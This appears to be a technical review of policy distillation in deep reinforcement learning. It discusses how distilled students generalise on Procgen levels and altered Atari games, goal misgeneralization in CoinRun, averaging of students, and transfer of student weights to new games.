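The CoinRun student of Guillet and colleagues finished more than half of 100 levels that neither it nor its expert had seen, while the other two Procgen students, for BigFish and Jumper, barely transferred to unseen levels. New levels test whether an embedding is useful beyond the states it came from, but the scores are hard to interpret without knowing how well an agent would do without a useful embedding.

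### Running right and jumping

Guillet and colleagues think that distillation extracted CoinRun's simple policy of running right and jumping as soon as possible. When the student failed on a new level, it was usually because an enemy was in its path, yet it had matched its experts' scores on the 50 training levels. It may have relied on the scenery of each training level to learn when to jump, a kind of cue that distillation was supposed to filter out. Changing the background of a training level while leaving the enemies in place would test this.

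In BigFish, the student averaged about 14 points on the training levels. Experts averaged 30 on their own levels but only about 2 on each other's. The student had therefore learned far more about the 50 levels than any single expert, but none of it carried over to new ones. Guillet and colleagues attribute this to the small number of training levels and to the lack of a simple policy that works on every level of BigFish or Jumper. In Cobbe and colleagues' experiments, even networks trained on 1,000 levels did no better on new levels of these two games than networks trained on 100.

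### What random and blind players score

Keshari measured a baseline score for random play in eight Procgen games by picking actions uniformly at random on the same levels as the trained agents. This baseline is only roughly comparable with Guillet and colleagues' results, because Keshari used Procgen's easy mode and PPO agents with 200 training levels, while Guillet and colleagues used Rainbow experts with 50 levels and didn't name a difficulty setting. If their levels were harder, random play would probably score lower on them.

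The table gives Keshari's scores on held-out levels. The blind player is a policy that Cobbe and colleagues trained with the screen masked out to set the bottom of their scoring scale.

| Player | CoinRun | BigFish |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 3.28 | 0.84 |
| Trained without seeing the screen | 5 | 1 |
| PPO agent, actions sampled | 5.72 | 2.82 |
| PPO agent, top action only | 3.57 | 3.19 |
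| Top of the scale | 10 | 40 |

A CoinRun level gives 10 points for the coin and nothing otherwise, so the average score for random play corresponds to finishing about 33 per cent of levels. The student finishes "more than half", which is clearly better, but the blind player also finishes about half. Because it cannot see the screen, the blind player can only repeat one fixed mixture of actions, and Guillet and colleagues describe something close to a mixture of running right and jumping. If the student played each of the 100 levels once, it would need about 60 successes to be two standard errors above the blind player. Its score on the held-out levels is therefore weak evidence that its embedding contains anything useful about new levels.

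The saliency maps are also inconclusive. The CoinRun student had almost as many important pixels as its experts, but each map is rescaled to its own strongest pixel, so a network can have many important pixels even if its output hardly depends on the screen.

In BigFish, an expert scores 2 points on another expert's level, only slightly better than blind play. Keshari's agents trained on four times as many levels but did only a little better on new ones, and their lead over the random floor was not statistically significant after correction for testing eight games. Poor transfer in BigFish is evidently not specific to distillation. Keshari did not measure a floor for Jumper.

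### Sampled actions, top actions and duplicates

The same CoinRun networks scored 5.72 when Keshari sampled actions from their probabilities and 3.57, indistinguishable from random play, when they always took the most probable action. The difference was larger in Miner, a digging game, where sampling scored 5.93 and the most probable action scored 0.60, below the 1.17 of random play. In FruitBot, however, the most probable action scored higher than sampling, at 25.79 against 22.89.

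Keshari suggests that when a network scores several actions almost equally, the agent still takes the highest-scoring one, even if the difference is arbitrary. If that action is running into a wall, the agent repeats it until time is up, whereas sampling would eventually produce a jump. The experiments do not isolate this mechanism.

A value-based expert's trained policy is to take the top action. Its student could either take the top action or sample from its action probabilities, and Guillet and colleagues don't say which it did. If the student's targets used a temperature of 1, as in Parisotto and colleagues' work, actions with nearly equal Q-values would have nearly equal probabilities, and a student that sampled from them would often play almost at random. The students that matched their experts therefore probably took the top action. In that case, some failures on new levels could come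 from getting stuck rather than from failing to recognise an enemy.

Many of the 15 Procgen actions duplicate one another. To find the duplicates, Keshari copied the game at 400 states, tried every action from each state, and compared the screens and rewards over that step and the four idle steps that followed. The 15 actions produce nine distinct effects in CoinRun, nine in BigFish and four in FruitBot. In CoinRun, 59 per cent of the PPO agents' apparent indecision, measured as the entropy of their action probabilities, was between actions with identical effects in the current state.

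Duplicate actions do not explain why choosing the most probable action scored so poorly in CoinRun. When Keshari added up the probabilities of duplicate actions and chose the group with the highest total, the score fell further, to 2.71.

Duplicate actions could still affect a student's embedding. Two actions with identical effects have the same true Q-value, so estimation errors determine which one an expert ranks first. Fifty separately trained experts will break such ties differently. To reproduce all 50, the student has to recognise which level it is on, even when the choice between the labels doesn't affect the game. This works against the filtering that Guillet and colleagues hoped for. Merging the duplicates before training the student would remove the problem and make the action classifier's accuracy easier to interpret.

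### Agents that ignore the coin

A CoinRun agent can finish levels without having learned that the coin is the goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on levels with the coin in its usual place at the far right, then moved it to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training.

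An agent running right often hits a moved coin by accident, so the raw success rate can be misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59.1 per cent of the time, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. A method that kept learning on the changed levels without rewards reached 65.4 per cent. That is 9.9 percentage points above the baseline, compared with 3.6 for the standard agent.

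Varied training levels help only if they separate the coin from the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues' agents had already seen many different layouts, but placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere. In a maze game, however, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept relying on the reward's usual location until its possible positions covered a fairly large region.

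An agent's value estimates and actions can also go wrong in different ways. Langosco and colleagues compared the PPO agents' value estimates on 950 images with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, but the coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the value estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agents ran through it in all 114 cases in which they reached it. The value estimate had come to depend on the wall, while the policy had learned to go right.

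The same split could arise between a value-based expert and a student that copies its actions. The expert's Q-values must reflect how close the reward is, so it is useful for its embedding to encode the wall. The student only has to reproduce when the expert runs and jumps, which it could do without encoding the wall. Neither has to encode the coin if the coin never moves, and it probably never did for Guillet and colleagues' CoinRun experts, because each trained on a single level.

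### What the coin could reveal about a student

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, looked for information about the coin inside such an agent. They trained two helper policies on levels with moved coins. At each step, a helper chose whether the original agent or another agent that had learned to find moved coins should act. One helper received the screen, and the other received the original agent's embedding from the layer before the output.

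The helper that received the screen handed over in 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was absent. The helper that received the embedding handed over in 6.1 per cent of steps when the coin was visible and 13.4 per cent when it was absent. It tended to hand over near ledges, where many of the coins were, whether or not a coin was there. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the embedding does not represent the coin. This evidence is only suggestive, because handing over near ledges worked well and the helper may have gained little from using any trace of the coin in the embedding. A probe trained directly to detect the coin would be a stricter test.

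No one appears to have run this test on an expert and its distilled student, but one can work out what it would show. Suppose an expert ignores moved coins, and a student has learned to copy it on ordinary levels. A researcher trains probes on both agents' embeddings to predict the coin's position. The probes need levels with moved coins, because on ordinary levels they could predict the coin's position from that of the end wall.

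| Coin readable from expert? | Coin readable from student? | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Distillation removed something the expert's policy didn't use |
| Yes | Yes | The student kept the coin without needing it, or the coin slightly affects the expert's action probabilities |
| No | No | There was nothing for distillation to remove, so the pair says little about filtering |
| No | Yes | The student picked the coin up from the screen, so its embedding isn't just a reduced version of the expert's |

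The coin may be readable from an untrained network too, so a "yes" for the student means little unless its probe beats that baseline.

The first row would be the best evidence for the filtering explanation, but it would also show a risk of filtering, because the student would have lost information about the coin, which is the goal of the game. Distillation can only keep what the expert's policy used, which may differ from what the task requires. A student without the coin in its embedding would also have more to relearn if someone later trained it to collect coins in other places.

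Behaviour alone cannot distinguish these cases, because the student may run past the coin in all of them. Letting the student play during training can expose a cue that fails to predict the expert's action, but not a mistaken goal that the expert shares. Even on a level with a moved coin, the expert would still label the states with "run right". Adding the game's own rewards on such levels, as Spigler's method would allow, could correct that goal.

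### Altered Pong and other Atari games

Atari games have no held-out levels, but researchers can now change the games. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, made more than 200 variants by overwriting values in the console's memory while a game runs. Most variants are simpler than the original, so a lower score on those can't be due to a harder task.

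Their Pong variant tests whether agents use the opponent's paddle as a shortcut for locating the ball. In ordinary Pong, the computer-controlled opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's. In the variant, the paddle stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. Blüml and colleagues report that agents trained on ordinary Pong rely on the opponent's paddle to judge where the ball is, and that hiding that paddle or changing its behaviour lowers their scores. Saliency maps of these agents highlight the ball and both paddles, which would suggest to most viewers that the agents are following the ball.

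The researchers also tested about 130 people, each on one of 15 games and one variant of it. People did better on the variant in 13 of the games, while the agents mostly did worse. IMPALA, the most robust pixel-based agent, lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games, and DQN and C51 lost more. Agents that received a list of objects instead of pixels coped well with changed colours, but most changes to the gameplay still lowered their performance.

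Newer tests give a similar result. For *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can edit the rules directly. This allows changes that can't be made by editing the console's memory, such as moving the ladders in Kangaroo. They trained PPO agents on 15 of the original games, including Pong and Breakout, and tested them on altered versions without retraining. Performance usually dropped and rarely improved.

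A drop in score doesn't always mean that the agent relied on a wrong cue. *Physical Atari* (2026) describes robots that learn to play Atari games in real time. Policies for all six games scored worse when moved to a different robot body. In Pong, the transferred policy moved the paddle towards the ball but kept narrowly missing it. It was evidently following the ball, but a slight mismatch in timing made it miss. For this reason, variants that change one cue but not the timing are more informative.

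These studies did not compare an expert with a student network distilled from it. In Pong, a student would probably inherit the shortcut, because the opponent's paddle follows the ball no matter who is playing, so neither the expert's recordings nor the student's own play would expose it. Breakout is a better test of whether distillation discards information that the next move doesn't require. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested agents with recoloured bricks and, separately, with a recoloured score display and wall. If distillation does discard such information, these changes should reduce a Breakout student's score by a smaller proportion than its expert's. Scores would have to be measured relative to random play on the same variant, as Blüml and colleagues do, since some changes also make the game easier or harder for a random player.

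### Why an average of students can beat the expert

In Lyle and colleagues' experiments, students sometimes did better on new levels than the agents they had copied. One explanation is that value-based agents fit non-smooth targets early in training, which students never do. Another is that the targets keep changing in reinforcement learning but stay fixed for the student. Weltevrede and colleagues consider these explanations incomplete. They use symmetry to study how well students generalise to new variations of a task when the right action is the same in all of them.

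They distil the same agent several times, starting from different random weights, and average the students' outputs. For $N$ students, they prove a bound of the form

$$J^* - J_N \le K\left(\kappa\,C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

Here $J^*$ is the best possible return on the new variations and $J_N$ is the return of the averaged students. $K$, $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the task, the network and the data. $\kappa$ measures how far the most remote new variation is from the nearest training variation. The bound holds with a chosen probability, which affects $C_2$.

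For the simulated robot arm, the variations are rotations around the goal. If the nearest training position is at most an angle $\delta$ away, then $\kappa = 2\sin(\delta/2)$. Two evenly spaced training positions give $\kappa = 1.41$, four give 0.77 and eight give 0.39. The students' returns on new positions rose with the number of training positions.

The second term comes from the random starting weights. The students' outputs match on the training data but differ on other inputs, and averaging the students cancels part of the difference. With four training positions, a single student had a return of 0.78 on new positions, an average of ten students had 0.86 and an average of a hundred had 0.98. The return on the training positions was 1.17 in all three cases.

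The proof needs strong assumptions: infinitely wide networks, a policy that outputs a single number, an expert that plays perfectly on the training variations, and training data that covers their symmetry completely. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore also ran experiments in a grid world with four connected rooms, where most of these assumptions fail. The PPO agent scored 0.92 on its training layouts and 0.74 on new ones. An average of ten students did significantly better than the agent on new layouts if the distillation data included games from many additional starting points. Collecting that data took about 12 per cent as many steps as training the agent. Data from the agent's usual starting points alone gave worse results.

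The gain from averaging implies that the students do not all compute the same function, since their average would then be no better than any one of them. Students of the same expert can evidently behave identically in training and still respond differently to new states. Comparing one student's embedding with the expert's may therefore partly measure the effect of that student's random starting weights. Guillet and colleagues trained five students for each Procgen game. Averaging their action probabilities on the held-out CoinRun levels would show whether their failures near enemies are shared or differ from student to student.

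### Starting a new game from a student's weights

Guillet and colleagues did not test their Atari student on new games. They reasoned that a good embedding alone can't produce a good policy for a game with different rules, but left open whether it would be a useful starting point for further learning. Parisotto and colleagues had tested that possibility with their Actor-Mimic students in 2015, and their results are still the closest evidence.

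They trained two large students on 13 games, for 4 million frames per game. One learned only from the experts' action probabilities, and the other also used feature regression. Longer training hurt transfer, probably through overfitting. They then removed each student's output layer and trained the rest of the network as an ordinary DQN on a new game. For comparison, they trained a third network of the same design from random weights. The table gives the scores of all three after 4 and 10 million frames of the new game.

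| New game | Random start, 4 million | Policy only, 4 million | With features, 4 million | Random start, 10 million | Policy only, 10 million | With features, 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 102 | 271 | 192 | 259 | 311 | 226 |
| Video Pinball | 5,842 | 143,729 | 12,421 | 11,893 | 123,337 | 26,379 |
| Star Gunner | 1,084 | 1,667 | 23,406 | 45,322 | 53,642 | 56,839 |
| Krull | 7,030 | 6,971 | 7,582 | 6,005 | 7,835 | 6,923 |
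| Road Runner | 27,183 | 22,132 | 16,858 | 31,647 | 31,416 | 23,342 |
| Gopher | 1,540 | 925 | 1,073 | 1,539 | 1,142 | 982 |
| Robotank | 13.2 | 9.2 | 17.6 | 34.0 | 23.0 | 23.3 |

Starting from the policy-only student helped most in Breakout and Video Pinball. Parisotto and colleagues attribute this to training on Pong, one of the 13 source games, because all three games require the player to detect a ball and keep it in play. Adding feature regression reduced the gain in both games but increased it in Star Gunner. There, the student trained with feature regression passed 18,000 points after 3 million frames, while the policy-only student needed 7 million to reach that level and the random start needed 9 million. By 10 million frames, the three scores were fairly close.

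In Robotank, starting from a student eventually hurt performance. The student with features was ahead at 4 million frames, but from 5 million onwards the randomly initialized agent led both students by a growing margin. Robotank is a first-person tank game, unlike any of the source games, so the students' features may have been a poor place to start. In Krull, the problem is that any DQN tends to settle for dying quickly to reach one very high-scoring stage, which leaves little for a better start to improve.

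These scores fluctuate a lot. The policy-only student's Video Pinball score fell from 143,729 to 57,114 between 4 and 5 million frames, and Parisotto and colleagues don't report how much scores varied between independent runs. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but the leads in Video Pinball and Star Gunner lasted for several million frames.

Keeping more of the experts' features helped a great deal in one game and slowed learning in others, so on this evidence it is not better in general. The extra features may have included something that Star Gunner needs but the policies for the source games didn't, while in Breakout the agent may have had to unlearn them. Parisotto and colleagues did not examine the features, so these explanations are guesses.

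It is also unclear how much of the transfer came from the embedding. The new network inherited the convolutional filters too, and a filter that detects a small moving ball would be useful in Breakout regardless of the embedding. Repeating the test with the convolutional layers copied and the embedding layer reset to random weights would separate their effects. Distillation may not have been essential either, because Parisotto and colleagues did not test transfer from a network trained on the same 13 games by reinforcement learning. In Halvagal and colleagues' later experiments, transfer from DQNs trained by reward on a single game also helped a little in most new games.
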